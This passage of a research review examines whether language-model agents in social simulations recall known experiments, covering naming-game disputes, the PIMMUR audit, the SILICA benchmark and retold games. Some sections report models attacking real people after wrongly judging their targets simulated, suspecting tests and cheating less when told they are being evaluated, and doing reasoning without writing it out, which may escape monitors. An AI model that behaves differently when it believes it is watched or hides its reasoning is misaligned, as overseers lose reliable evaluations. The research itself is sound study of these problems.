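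That is reasonable evidence against recall of the naming game but weak evidence against recall in general, because the models could still have been using a lesson from two-player games, such as "repeat what worked". The answers also reflect how the models interpreted the prompt before play began. An agent whose partner keeps changing letters unpredictably might revise that interpretation, as some human participants did in an earlier laboratory version of the game. Flint Ashery and colleagues mention those participants and suggest studying whether models do the same.

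The two-player reading leads to their best argument about group agreement. GPT-4.1 predicted that rational players would "lock in" to their first successful choice and keep it for the rest of the game. Suppose that agents 1 and 2 match on Q, agents 3 and 4 match on M, and all four lock in. Agents 1 and 3 will then fail to match every time they meet. A group of 24 would split into several camps and stay split. Since the real groups agreed, the agents can't have been following the strategy GPT-4.1 described.

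This argument works against a rigid script, but Barrie and Törnberg asked only what to do after a success, and a model could also have read that players should adapt when a choice stops working. The argument also assumes that the first matches are on different names. If every agent already leans towards A, as single Llama 3 agents did with the full alphabet, sticking with the first match would produce agreement on A almost immediately.

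The team then points to the trials in which committed minorities got whole groups to change their letter. Agents acting out a fixed path towards one letter would have ignored a few dissenters, and agents that had learned to stick with an established convention would have resisted them. The result shows that the agents respond to what their partners do, which rules out a script that ignores the history in the prompt. But it doesn't rule out recall of a more flexible rule such as "follow your recent partners", which an agent reasoning from the payoffs would also follow.

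The thresholds can't settle whether the agents were repeating the human result, in which groups tip at about 25 percent, because no agent could have acted on that number. Each agent saw only its own last five interactions, so it couldn't know how many of the others were committed, or even that the group existed. An agent could still recall a rule for its own behaviour.

The Llama 3.1 groups that switched from Q to M without any pressure are the hardest case for Barrie and Törnberg. Every agent had a record of five successes with Q, and the models in the probe mostly answered that players should repeat a success. The reply counts the switch as evidence for complex group dynamics and against leakage, but neither explanation in the original dispute predicts it. The switch contradicts the remembered lesson, and it contradicts strategic play just as much, because an agent playing for points has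 no reason to give up a letter that has earned 100 points every time.

Flint Ashery and colleagues' last point is that a model may recognise a game without using what it knows, which they concede is difficult to test conclusively. Their study contains some evidence for it. Agents often treated their partner as an opponent and sometimes accepted a loss to harm that partner, so a model can describe a coordination game correctly and still play it badly.

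### Which claims survive

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "emergent". Flint Ashery and colleagues call group-wide coordination emergent when it results from purely local interactions without a central authority. By that definition, a convention could be emergent even if every agent had learned from a textbook to repeat a successful choice. Barrie and Törnberg instead ask whether the behaviour is new or comes from the training text, so both sides could be right about the same group.

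The table below shows what each explanation predicts for the four main findings. It includes a preference for one label over another, which participants in the original dispute treated mostly as a bias to control for or a result to report.

| Finding | Recall of how coordination games go | Reasoning from the payoffs | Preference for a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group agrees on one name | Expected | Expected | Expected if the preference is strong |
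| The same name keeps winning | No prediction | No prediction | Expected |
| A committed minority takes over | Expected if agents recall a flexible rule | Expected | Easier when the minority plays the preferred name |
| Llama 3.1 leaves Q for M | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |

Barrie and Törnberg are right about the first finding. Agreement alone isn't enough to distinguish recall from reasoning, and the reply doesn't change that. The reply is more successful on the second and fourth findings, because nobody has published an experiment in which M beats Q. But ruling out the literature on conventions as the source of a result doesn't show that interaction alone produced it, since the models may have preferred M before they interacted.

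### Shuffling the list in SILICA

A later experiment shows how easily a researcher can mistake one of these explanations for another. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) included a naming game in SILICA, a set of five games with published human results for comparison. The game again had ten names and 24 agents, each with a memory of five interactions. The 12 models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. A group counted as having formed a convention once at least 95 percent of its last 50 interactions were matches.

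Ten of the 12 models usually formed a convention. Six did so after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the rule could detect one, when each agent had played only about four times. Bin Tareaf had kept detailed records for five of those six. In all five, the agents matched in each of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. Random choices would have produced about two matches in 20.

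The agents seemed to have nothing to negotiate, and Bin Tareaf first concluded that they were retrieving a convention instead of forming one, which fits Barrie and Törnberg's objection well. However, every agent had seen the ten names in the same order, and the program entered the first name on the list whenever it couldn't read a reply. Agents that had never read about conventions would have produced the same data if they picked the first name.

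Bin Tareaf noticed this when comparing transcripts with the summary statistics, and reran the game with a different random order for each agent and a random name in place of any unreadable reply. The five models still agreed, but they needed between 75 and 129 interactions, or roughly 6 to 11 turns per agent. Gemma-2, which was already slower, went from 130 to 250 interactions. Qwen2.5-7B agreed in only two of its three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as before.

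The retrieval reading was wrong, because the instant agreement depended on a shared list. Without one, the agents sometimes failed to match and had to adjust to one another, which that reading had ruled out. But the five models and Gemma-2 still converged on the same name, so list order can't be the whole explanation either. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents share a preference for the label itself and resolve any remaining disagreement through negotiation.

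That conclusion is probably right, though the control is small and changes both the order of the list and the handling of unreadable replies. If such replies were common, the new handling could account for some of the delay. R1-Distill, the only model in the set with reasoning training, doesn't fit the pattern. Its groups agreed as quickly as before, but on E instead of A, so the order of the list affected which name they chose and not how long they took.

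This does not undermine the original study, which already shuffled the letters at every interaction. Its agents also rarely matched in their first meetings, so they had disagreements to resolve. Bin Tareaf's result is mainly a warning about new sandboxes. Two researchers could run what looks like the same game, and one would see instant agreement only because of how the program printed a list.

### What a preference for a label explains

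A preference for a label is a tendency to choose one option over equally good ones because of its name. Like recall, it comes from training, but the model needn't have read about the naming game or any other experiment. A model might favour A because A comes first in so many lists, and it could do so even when simply asked to pick a letter.

Such a preference can produce a lot of agreement before the agents have learned anything. Suppose each agent chooses A with 70 percent probability and splits the other 30 percent evenly among nine other names. When two agents first meet, they both choose A 49 percent of the time and match on another name about 1 percent of the time. Half of first meetings therefore succeed, compared with one in ten if agents choose at random. After that, agents only need to repeat names that succeed and drop names that fail for A to take over.

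Something similar may be happening in SILICA. After shuffling, the groups that reached agreement still did so 2 to 28 times faster than the classical simulation, which takes a median of 2,076 interactions. Agents in that simulation start with no preference, so they need many more interactions to agree.

In the original study the preference was harder to see because it did not appear in the agents' first choices. Flint Ashery and colleagues found it by giving single Llama 3.1 agents different histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M, failing both times, chose M next in 84.8 percent of cases. With the letters swapped throughout that history, it chose Q next in only 45.1 percent. If the letters were interchangeable, the two figures would be the same.

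This difference helps explain how the group gets to M. After a single failed meeting, Llama 3.1 agents almost always switched to the other letter. If both players in a failed pair switch, they swap letters, and the number of agents using each letter stays the same. A group that followed this rule exactly would never agree. But after one success and then one failure, agents that had been using Q switched 93.6 percent of the time, and agents that had been using M switched only 84.1 percent of the time. Each failed meeting between two such agents therefore increases the number using M by about 0.1 on average.

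"Collective bias" is thus a slightly misleading name. The bias appears in how a single agent responds to a history, though not in its first choice, so researchers can measure it without running a group. Flint and colleagues do this in their follow-up. With two names, each remembered interaction has four possible forms, so a memory of up to five interactions has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible states. They extracted a model's choice probabilities for every state and used them to simulate groups of any size. The results were close to those of groups that called the model each time.

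They did this for four models and 11 pairs of words, and found that interaction could strengthen an agent's first preference, create one where there had been none, or reverse it. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", for instance, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With "her" and "his", single agents of all four models behaved almost identically, but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his". The models are very unlikely to have learned these outcomes from published naming games, which can't have given different models opposite answers.

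Larger groups settled on the favoured word more often, and above a certain size they chose it every time they reached agreement. That size was two agents for some combinations of model and words and around 10,000 for others. Anagnou and Salge argue that a shared habit counts as a norm only if similar groups could have settled on a different one. By their test, the same naming game can produce a norm in a small group but only a predictable result in a large one.

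Researchers often choose neutral names to remove label preferences, but this may not be enough. Flint Ashery and colleagues generated pairs of random six-character strings and kept only the pairs for which a model with no history showed almost no preference. Groups of Llama 3 agents still favoured one string over the other. A version of Llama 3.1 without any instruction training also developed a preference after one interaction, so the later stages of training can't be the only cause. Random strings make recall of the particular names unlikely, but a preference can still appear once the agent has a history.

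A better check is to swap the two names throughout a history and see whether the agent's choice swaps too. If it doesn't, the agent is responding to the label. This test can't fully separate preference from strategy, because an agent that expects its partner to choose A has a good reason to choose A too. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a focal point. Asking the same model to choose a letter when nothing depends on matching would help show whether it prefers A or is trying to guess its partner's choice.

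Label preferences also complicate the comparison with human tipping points. Bin Tareaf introduced committed minorities of 10 to 40 percent and could estimate a threshold for seven models. Two tipped at 20 percent and five at 30 percent or more, so none fell within the human range of 21 to 25 percent. For two other models, no tested minority succeeded. The models that tipped at 20 percent missed the human range by less than one agent, since 20 percent of 24 agents is 4.8 and 21 percent is 5.04. The larger differences could come from the strength of each model's bias toward the established name. In the original study, a single agent in 48 could move a Llama 3 group from Q to M, but moving it from M to Q took six. A researcher who tests only one direction could report either number as the model's tipping point.

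## Asking whether the agents recognise the experiment

A recognition probe is a question, put to a model outside the simulation, about which known experiment the instructions resemble. Barrie and Törnberg used one when they asked 14 models about the naming game. A probe takes only a few calls to the model, so a designer can run one before building the sandbox. But it is easy to word badly, and even a well-worded probe measures what a model can name, which may have little to do with how it plays.

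### Running the probe

Researchers should give the model exactly the prompt an agent receives, including the rules, payoffs, stated goal and record of earlier rounds. A summary from the paper is a poor substitute because it tends to contain words like "cooperation" or "convention" that the agents never see. Researchers should test a late prompt as well as the first one, because a fishing game may be recognisable as the tragedy of the commons only after the prompt records six months of shrinking catches.

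Researchers should use a separate conversation to ask whether an agent recognises the experiment. Asking an agent during a run whether it is playing the ultimatum game puts that name into its record, where it may affect every later choice. Bin Tareaf kept SILICA's probe outside the playing session and separately tested the effect of naming the game. The separate conversation should use the same model version and settings as the agents, and each question should be repeated several times because answers vary.

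The wording matters most. Some questions give away part of the answer:

| Question | What it gives away |
|---|---|
| What is this text, and what might somebody use it for? | Almost nothing |
| Does this situation resemble anything you know? | There may be a resemblance to find |
| Which social science experiment does this replicate? | It is a replication, and of a social science experiment |
| Is this the ultimatum game? | The answer |

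A sensible approach is to ask the open question first and each later one in a fresh conversation. A model clearly recognises the ultimatum game if it names it in reply to the first question, but it may just be agreeing if it only says yes to the last.

Researchers should write down the acceptable answers beforehand and score four levels separately: the kind of situation ("bargaining"), the name of the game, the particular published experiment, and its result. An agent that can name the game can repeat the textbook solution, but to repeat a human result it must also recall that result. The models that named the price-forecasting experiment but got the size of its bubble wrong would pass the third level and fail the fourth.

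The set of texts should also include some invented scenarios that don't copy any experiment. If a model matches a third of those to a famous experiment, its correct answers elsewhere deserve less trust.

### Searching the agents' reasoning

If agents write out their reasoning before they choose, a researcher can search it for the names of games, theories and authors. This can catch recognition during play without a question to prompt it. The researcher can also compare the choices of agents that mention a theory with those of agents that don't.

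Naming a theory isn't always a sign of recall. An agent that writes "Nash equilibrium" and then works through the payoffs is doing what Horton and colleagues' better student does. An agent that writes "people usually reject offers like this" and then rejects the offer gives much more reason to suspect recall. Somebody has to read the passages, because a word count can't distinguish the two cases.

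What a model writes may also be a poor guide to why it acts. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people during a cybersecurity test. In replications, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its answers to direct questions were therefore bad predictors of its actions, and the same may be true of answers to recognition probes.

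If no agent mentions a theory, that is weaker evidence than it used to be that the agents haven't recognised the experiment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a maths problem models can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recognising the ultimatum game presumably takes much less work, so an agent could probably do it without writing anything about it.

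### How a leading question inflates recognition

The best-known recognition probe is in *The PIMMUR Principles*, and its wording is leading. After each study's prompt, the auditors told the model to forget its previous instructions and infer the user's intention. They asked it to say whether the design was "a replication of some social experiments" and finally to name "the social phenomenon that the user is studying on you".

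The word "whether" allows the model to answer no, but the last request assumes that somebody is studying a social phenomenon. A model that recognises nothing still has to name something, and the prompt usually contains good clues. In one of the audited studies, agents answered a multiple-choice question after reading how many other agents had picked each option. Somebody who had never heard of a conformity experiment could guess "conformity" from that prompt.

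Suppose a model recognises 40 of 100 scenarios. If it guesses correctly on 5 percent of the other 60 when asked an open question, it scores 43. If a leading question narrows the options enough for it to guess correctly on half of them, it scores 70, although it still recognises only 40. These numbers are invented, and the real gap will depend on the prompts. A designer can measure it by asking both questions about the same text.

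An open question can also inflate recognition, because any question prompts the model to look for a resemblance to a known experiment, which an agent deciding how many fish to catch may never do.

### The PIMMUR audit

The January 2026 version of the audit covers 42 studies published between 2023 and 2025, compared with 576 in another version. The auditors could not access the simulation frameworks of eight studies, so they assessed the other 34. They gave the prompts from all 34 to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-235B. Human annotators marked an answer correct only if it named the phenomenon and accurately described how it works.

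The models gave 81 correct answers out of 170 (47.6 percent). GPT-4o and Qwen3 did best, with 18 of 34 studies each (52.9 percent), and Llama 4 Scout did worst, with 13. The auditors report that the models were often better than human annotators at recognising classic experiments.

Recognition rates differed sharply between studies. All five models identified the purpose of ten of the 34 studies, including the fishery simulation by Piatti and colleagues, and none identified the purpose of another twelve. If every answer had been an independent draw with the average 47.6 percent chance of success, the models would have been unanimous on only about two studies. Recognition therefore depends much more on the prompt than on which of these models reads it, and the average is not the chance that a given sandbox will be recognisable.

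A study failed the audit's test of concealment if at least three of the five models identified its purpose, and half of the studies failed. This rule is convenient for an audit but wrong for a designer, who needs to know whether the model that will play recognises the game, regardless of whether the other four do.

The auditors also assessed five other principles, such as whether agents have distinct profiles and whether they really interact. They report that 90.7 percent of studies violate at least one principle, but no whole number of studies out of 34 gives that percentage. Three of the 34 satisfied all six principles: a simulated town and two simulations of social media. The auditors suggest that the wide range of possible actions in these three hid what the researchers were studying. The other 31 did not all have a problem with recall, since a study could fail merely because its agents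 had no personalities.

### What happened when the auditors hid the experiment

The auditors then reran five of the experiments following their own principles. In two of the reruns, they mainly removed instructions that told the agents how to behave. In the other three, they also tried to hide the experiment from the agents.

One of them concerned social balance, a theory that goes back to the psychologist Fritz Heider. In the version used here, a group of three is balanced if all three are friends, if all three are enemies, or if two are friends who share an enemy. It is unbalanced if, say, A is friends with both B and C, who are enemies. In the original study, agents read who liked whom and then decided whether to change their own feelings towards the others. The auditors tested this with three Llama 3 agents, running each of the 64 possible starting patterns of one-way likes and dislikes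 ten times.

In the redesign, agents had names, personalities and a changing picture of the group. They expressed their attitudes in ordinary sentences, which a sentiment-analysis program turned back into likes and dislikes. Each agent had to work out how the other two felt about each other from five rounds of group conversation, instead of reading it directly. The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7 to 34.4 percent.

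The auditors also tested the changes in steps. Changing the form of interaction alone made almost no difference. They report that adding profiles reduced the balanced share by 14 percent and concealment by 26 percent. Since the whole fall was 26.3 percentage points, the second figure is probably the fall with all the changes in place. In that case, profiles account for about 14 points and concealment for about 12. If the two figures are separate effects, they add up to more than the total, so their effects must overlap.

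Even the part credited to concealment has another explanation, because the agents also lost information. If A and B are friends, the group is balanced only if A feels the same way about C as B does. An agent that aims for balance and knows how B feels will get it right every time. If it has to guess from conversation and is right 70 percent of the time, balance falls by 30 points, even though its aim hasn't changed. A fairer test would keep the facts about who likes whom and hide only the cues that point to Heider. The sentiment program could also count a polite sentence about an enemy as a like.

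What the agents wrote is better evidence of recall than the separate recognition probe, which the auditors gave to five other models but not to the Llama 3 model that played. With the original prompt, the agents often cited Heider's theory by name to justify their decisions. But the auditors describe these agents both as reciting sociology textbooks and as trying to meet the researcher's expectations, which are different mechanisms. An agent could try to please the researcher without repeating a known result.

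Some balance also remained in the redesigned groups, so saying that it vanished is an exaggeration. If both members of each pair must feel the same way, only five of the 64 starting patterns (about 8 percent) are balanced, and the share of redesigned groups that ended up balanced was well above that.

The herd-effect rerun used GPT-4o mini. In the original, the agent read how many others had chosen each answer and could then change its own. In the redesign, it talked for five rounds with agents that the researchers had told to favour a particular answer, and it had to infer the majority view. It switched to the others' answer much less often in the redesign, and in some configurations hardly at all.

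This change, too, both hid the experiment and replaced the information the agents received. A count of ten agents choosing B is some evidence that B is correct, and an agent with no other information might reasonably switch. In a conversation, the agent also hears the others' reasons, and if those are bad, it has good grounds to keep its own answer. The auditors ran no step-by-step comparison here, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from concealment.

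The third rerun had the opposite result. In it, a network of 300 agents grows as each newcomer chooses up to three friends. The textbook prediction is that newcomers prefer agents who already have many friends, so a few agents end up with a very large number and most with only a few (a power law). The auditors removed everyone's friend counts from the original prompt and let newcomers talk to everyone before choosing. The power law then fitted better, with R² rising from 0.56 to 0.93, and its exponent moved closer to the one found on Twitter.

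The textbook pattern became clearer when the theory was hidden, even though the agents could no longer see who was popular. If the agents had produced the pattern by recalling the theory, hiding it should have weakened the pattern. Perhaps some personalities appealed to nearly everyone. Removing a cue can therefore strengthen a textbook result as well as weaken it, and a researcher who changes several features at once won't know which change was responsible.

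### Recognition and behaviour in SILICA

Bin Tareaf's SILICA probe recorded whether each model could name the game from its instructions, and this recognition predicted none of the behavioural measures. That seems to contradict the social-balance result, where hiding the theory apparently changed how agents behaved.

One reason both can hold is that they compare different things. SILICA compares models that recognise a game with models that don't, while the PIMMUR audit compared the same model under two prompts. In SILICA's repeated prisoner's dilemma, models' average cooperation ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Suppose six of 12 models recognise the game, and recognition shifts each one's cooperation by 26 points. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is about 21 points (36 × √(1/6 + 1/6)), so a comparison between models would usually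 miss an effect of that size. If nearly all the models recognise the game, there are few left to compare them with.

The games also differ in whether recognising them implies a particular choice. Under balance theory, an agent that learns its friend dislikes a third agent should dislike that agent too. The literature on the prisoner's dilemma contains conflicting lessons, so two models could both recognise the game and recall opposite ones. Recognition would then not predict which choice a model makes, even if recall determined every choice.

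The agents in SILICA also had less opportunity to reason their way to a theory, because they returned a single structured action, with an optional reason that had no effect on play. A model might name a game when asked but never think of it while choosing. It's also possible that concealment had no effect in the social-balance rerun and that the missing information caused the whole fall.

SILICA's result is a good reason not to dismiss a study just because its models can name the game. But it doesn't show that recognition is harmless, particularly for frontier models, since SILICA tested only small ones. It is somewhat safer to infer that a model is less likely to be recalling the game if it can't name it after open and leading questions, though it may still be following a familiar story that it can't attribute to any experiment.

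### Recognising an experiment and suspecting a test

An agent can suspect it is being tested without recognising the experiment. A neat payoff table, players called A and B and a promise of meaningless points are enough to raise that suspicion. Suspicion and recognition need separate questions, because a new story or an invented game may remove recognition but not suspicion.

In safety tests, models now very often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 percent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That test examined safety behaviour rather than a social game, but designers using current models should probably expect a lot of suspicion in a sandbox too. If agents are equally suspicious in the original and altered versions of a game,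 suspicion can't easily explain a difference between the two. But it can still make both versions a bad guide to how agents behave in deployment.

Agents that suspect they are in an experiment sometimes behave differently. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The effect varies widely between models. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick test on a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

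An agent's belief about the purpose of a test may matter more than whether it suspects it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety evaluations and in real use. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective and telling it an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The line that peralice added may have worked partly because it also hinted that the objective was to measure behaviour.

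An agent that recognises a famous experiment may try to do what it thinks the researcher wants. In the commons dilemma, for example, it may conclude that the researcher is looking for restraint and fish less than it otherwise would. That would be neither recall of Hardin's story nor a response to the payoffs. To check for this, a researcher can add a probe question asking what the person who wrote the text would count as good behaviour. If the agents' choices match their answers even when the payoffs favour a different choice, the agents are probably trying to pass a test.

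### Reading recognition from inside the model

All of these methods depend on what a model writes. An internal probe instead uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Researchers collect activations from two sets of texts, such as tests and ordinary conversations, and find a pattern that distinguishes the two sets. They can then check for that pattern while an agent is playing, without asking the agent anything.

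Anthropic already runs a similar check for suspicion of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript from a behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. 43 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 36 percent of Opus 5.5's. cheema objects that these figures don't show the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The same objection applies to a recognition probe that reports only how many models named the game.

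Researchers can study the effect by suppressing the pattern and watching what changes. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card (the safety report published with a model) on such an experiment. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed one pattern associated with testing, the model mentioned tests less often and misaligned behaviour rose moderately. Suppressing random patterns had much smaller effects, so the change was not just due to tampering with the model.

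Anthropic's measurements come from safety audits, not social games, and both Bin Tareaf and the PIMMUR auditors relied on written answers. But Anthropic's method would suit a sandbox well. A researcher could look for a pattern that separates descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma from descriptions of other two-player games, check it on new texts, and suppress it while the agents play. If the agents then stopped defecting in a version where defecting has no advantage, that would be strong evidence that recognition had been driving their choices.

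The main difficulty is that a pattern for the prisoner's dilemma may also carry the model's understanding of the rules. Suppressing it could confuse the agents, and their play could then be mistaken for play that doesn't rely on recall of the textbook. The researcher would have to check that the agents can still state the payoffs for each combination of choices, and repeat the test suppressing random patterns. The method also requires access to the model's internals. Outside researchers have this access for open-weight models like those in SILICA, but usually not for commercial ones.

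## Retelling the scenario while keeping its payoffs

A recognition probe measures what a model can name, but it doesn't show whether recognition affects how the agents play. A researcher can test this by retelling the scenario with a new setting, player names and action names while keeping the payoffs and rules. An agent that reasons from the payoffs should play a retold prisoner's dilemma the way it plays the original, but one that defects because the original prompt reads like a textbook passage may play differently.

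A change in the agents' behaviour is more informative than no change. It shows that something other than the payoffs was influencing them, though not necessarily a remembered experiment. If their behaviour stays the same, they may be reasoning from the payoffs, but they may also have recognised the game under its new story, or they may cooperate or defect in every game.

### How to retell a game

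The lightest disguise removes a game's recognisable wording and keeps everything else. The prompts in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* never mentioned the game's name or a prison, and the agents chose between blue and yellow. A model could probably still have recognised the game from its famous payoff structure.

A full retelling needs a test of whether the game is still the same. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, call a retelling payoff-equivalent if each original action corresponds to exactly one new action, and every combination of new actions pays each player what the original combination did. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the two players' original actions, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ the rules for renaming them, *u* the original payoffs and *u*′ the retold ones. For each player *i* and every pair of actions,

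*u*′ᵢ(ℓ₁(*a*₁), ℓ₂(*a*₂)) = *u*ᵢ(*a*₁, *a*₂)

In this invented example, two sound technicians restore old recordings in separate studios that share a power line. They work for different clients and will never meet. Before starting, each sets a filter to Moss or Flint without knowing the other's setting, and the filters interfere with each other through the line. If both choose Moss, each restores 3 recordings. If both choose Flint, each restores 1. If they choose differently, the technician on Flint restores 5 and the one on Moss restores none. Each wants to restore as many recordings as possible for their own client.

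| Prisoner's dilemma | Retold version |
|---|---|
| Row player, column player | North technician, south technician |
| Cooperate | Moss |
| Defect | Flint |
| Points | Restored recordings |
| Both cooperate: 3, 3 | Both Moss: 3, 3 |
| Row cooperates, column defects: 0, 5 | North Moss, south Flint: 0, 5 |
| Row defects, column cooperates: 5, 0 | North Flint, south Moss: 5, 0 |
| Both defect: 1, 1 | Both Flint: 1, 1 |

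The definition requires eight payoffs to match those in the original game, one for each player in each of the four combinations of choices. For example, the north technician gets nothing for choosing Moss when the other technician chooses Flint, just as the row player gets nothing for cooperating with a defector.

Some details of the story keep the agent from playing a different game. If the technicians worked for the same client, an agent might reasonably choose Moss to increase the total number of recordings. If they were going to meet again, the agent might treat the choice as the start of a repeated game. Checking the equation wouldn't reveal either problem, because it covers only the payoffs from a single choice by each player. In a sandbox with many rounds, the researcher also has to preserve the number of rounds, what the agents know about when the game ends, what they see of earlier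 play and whether they can talk to each other. The researcher should also swap the labels Moss and Flint in half of the runs, in case the model tends to pick one of the words regardless of the payoffs.

Researchers who want hundreds of stories usually ask a language model to write them, which makes it harder to guarantee that each story is equivalent to the original game. In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B write prisoner's dilemma stories from the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, but told it not to state the numbers. In their printed example, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible loan terms. If both choose strict terms, they achieve moderate success. If only one does, the other gains a short-term boost to its reputation or influence. A reader could easily prefer the moderate success to the boost. Cooperating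 would then be the best reply to a cooperator, and the story would no longer describe a prisoner's dilemma.

In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 turn risks from a public database into 1,535 stories about six simple games, with numerical payoffs attached to each story. They then used a program to check the payoffs, which were in the right order for the intended game in 1,530 stories. This check is useful but weaker than payoff equivalence, because the sizes of the payoffs can vary. It also covers only the attached numbers, while the example story, about autonomous weapons, describes the outcomes in phrases such as "rough military parity".

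### Early retellings

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, were early to change experiments because the models had almost certainly read about them. They simulated four classic studies and wrote new material for three: 24 sentences for a study of wording that readers tend to misparse, five general-knowledge questions, and a scenario to replace Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an authority figure orders participants to give someone increasingly strong electric shocks. They kept the standard ultimatum game but varied the players' names and the offers.

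The general-knowledge questions show that new material can do little to prevent recall. In the original experiment, people's individual estimates varied widely. With one of the newer models, most of the simulated participants gave exactly correct answers to all ten questions, including the five new ones. The model still knew the answers to the new questions, even though they weren't copied from the original experiment.

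Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, varied the setting and the game separately by combining four games with five settings: a summit between heads of state, a meeting between chief executives, a conference on environmental commitments, a talk between teammates competing for a promotion, and a chat between friends. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each played every combination 300 times. On average, the setting mattered more than the game for GPT-3.5, and the game mattered more for the other two models.

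Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues later read the cooperation rates for the business and friendship settings from the published charts, so the figures below are approximate. In the harmony game, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is always the better choice.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, business | Prisoner's dilemma, friends | Harmony game, business | Harmony game, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
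| GPT-3.5 | 8.7% | 32.3% | 19.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 3.3% | 91.3% | 86.0% | 100% |

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose a robustness score that equals 1 when a model chooses the same way in both stories and 0 when its choices are completely different. The score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, scaled to run from 0 to 1. For the prisoner's dilemma rates in the table, the score is about 0.94 for GPT-3.5 and 0.05 for GPT-4. But GPT-3.5 also defected most of the time in the harmony game, so its high score is partly due to how little it responded to the payoffs. A stable choice across stories is therefore impressive only if the agent changes its choice when the payoffs change.

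GPT-4's reversal isn't clear evidence of recall either. In the business setting it defected in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in the harmony game, as a selfish player should. With a friend it cooperated in both. Lorè and Heydari report that its explanations cited the value of a long-term relationship, even though the prompt described a game with no such relationship, so the retelling had changed the game GPT-4 was responding to. They also found that GPT-4 often misdescribed other games as versions of the prisoner's dilemma, which looks more like textbook recall.

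### How much the story matters

Later studies used many more stories. Robinson and Burden's stories covered business, sport, social events and politics in several periods. The players were allies, enemies or neutral, and the world was real or imaginary. For each combination, Robinson and Burden generated 100 stories and presented each one twice, with the option labels A and B swapped the second time. GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72 percent of cases and with enemies in 44 percent.

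Some of the largest effects did not show up in the averages. GPT-4o cooperated 59 percent of the time overall in both real and imaginary worlds. Among allies in fifth-century politics, however, it cooperated 98 percent of the time in the real world and 37 percent in an imaginary one, and the other two models showed similar drops. A researcher who had tried only that pair of stories would have wrongly concluded that real history generally makes models cooperate more.

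The models often pointed out that a story had the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Robinson and Burden report that the models' choices varied just as much among the stories where they pointed this out. This is good evidence against a fixed script of recognising the game and then defecting. It doesn't rule out that the models recalled different lessons for different stories, such as loyalty between allies and suspicion between enemies.

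Cobben and colleagues found a similarly wide spread between models. In 490 high-stakes prisoner's dilemma stories, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the cooperative action 98 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 49 percent of these stories, but only 1.5 percent of the time in Affonso's games with neutral labels. The two studies also differ in their payoffs and format, so the story may not explain the whole gap. Still, it would be risky to conclude from the neutral games alone that GPT-5 Nano follows the textbook solution.

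Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote 40 payoff-equivalent versions of each of seven economic games and gave them to several models. For each model and game, they used some of the versions to fit a formula that predicts choices from the payoffs. They then compared this formula with one fitted directly to a version they had left out. The distance between the two formulas ranges from 0, when both describe the model's behaviour on that version equally well, to 1.

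The average distance was 0.349. It was only 0.052 for choices between lotteries and about 0.2 for the beauty contest and games presented as payoff tables. It was between 0.46 and 0.53 for the public goods, ultimatum and dictator games and the trust game (in which one player sends money that the other may partly return). Retelling therefore matters most in the kinds of games that social sandboxes use.

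These distances are upper limits on how misleading the first formula could be, so 0.349 doesn't mean that the story changed 35 percent of choices. The effect looks smaller on another measure: knowing which version a model had read explained an extra 7.6 percent of the variation in its choices when it answered directly, and 3.4 percent when it reasoned first. Reasoning cut the distance for payoff tables by about 80 percent but raised it for the ultimatum game by 21 percent, perhaps because the models reasoned about fairness in whatever terms the story suggested.

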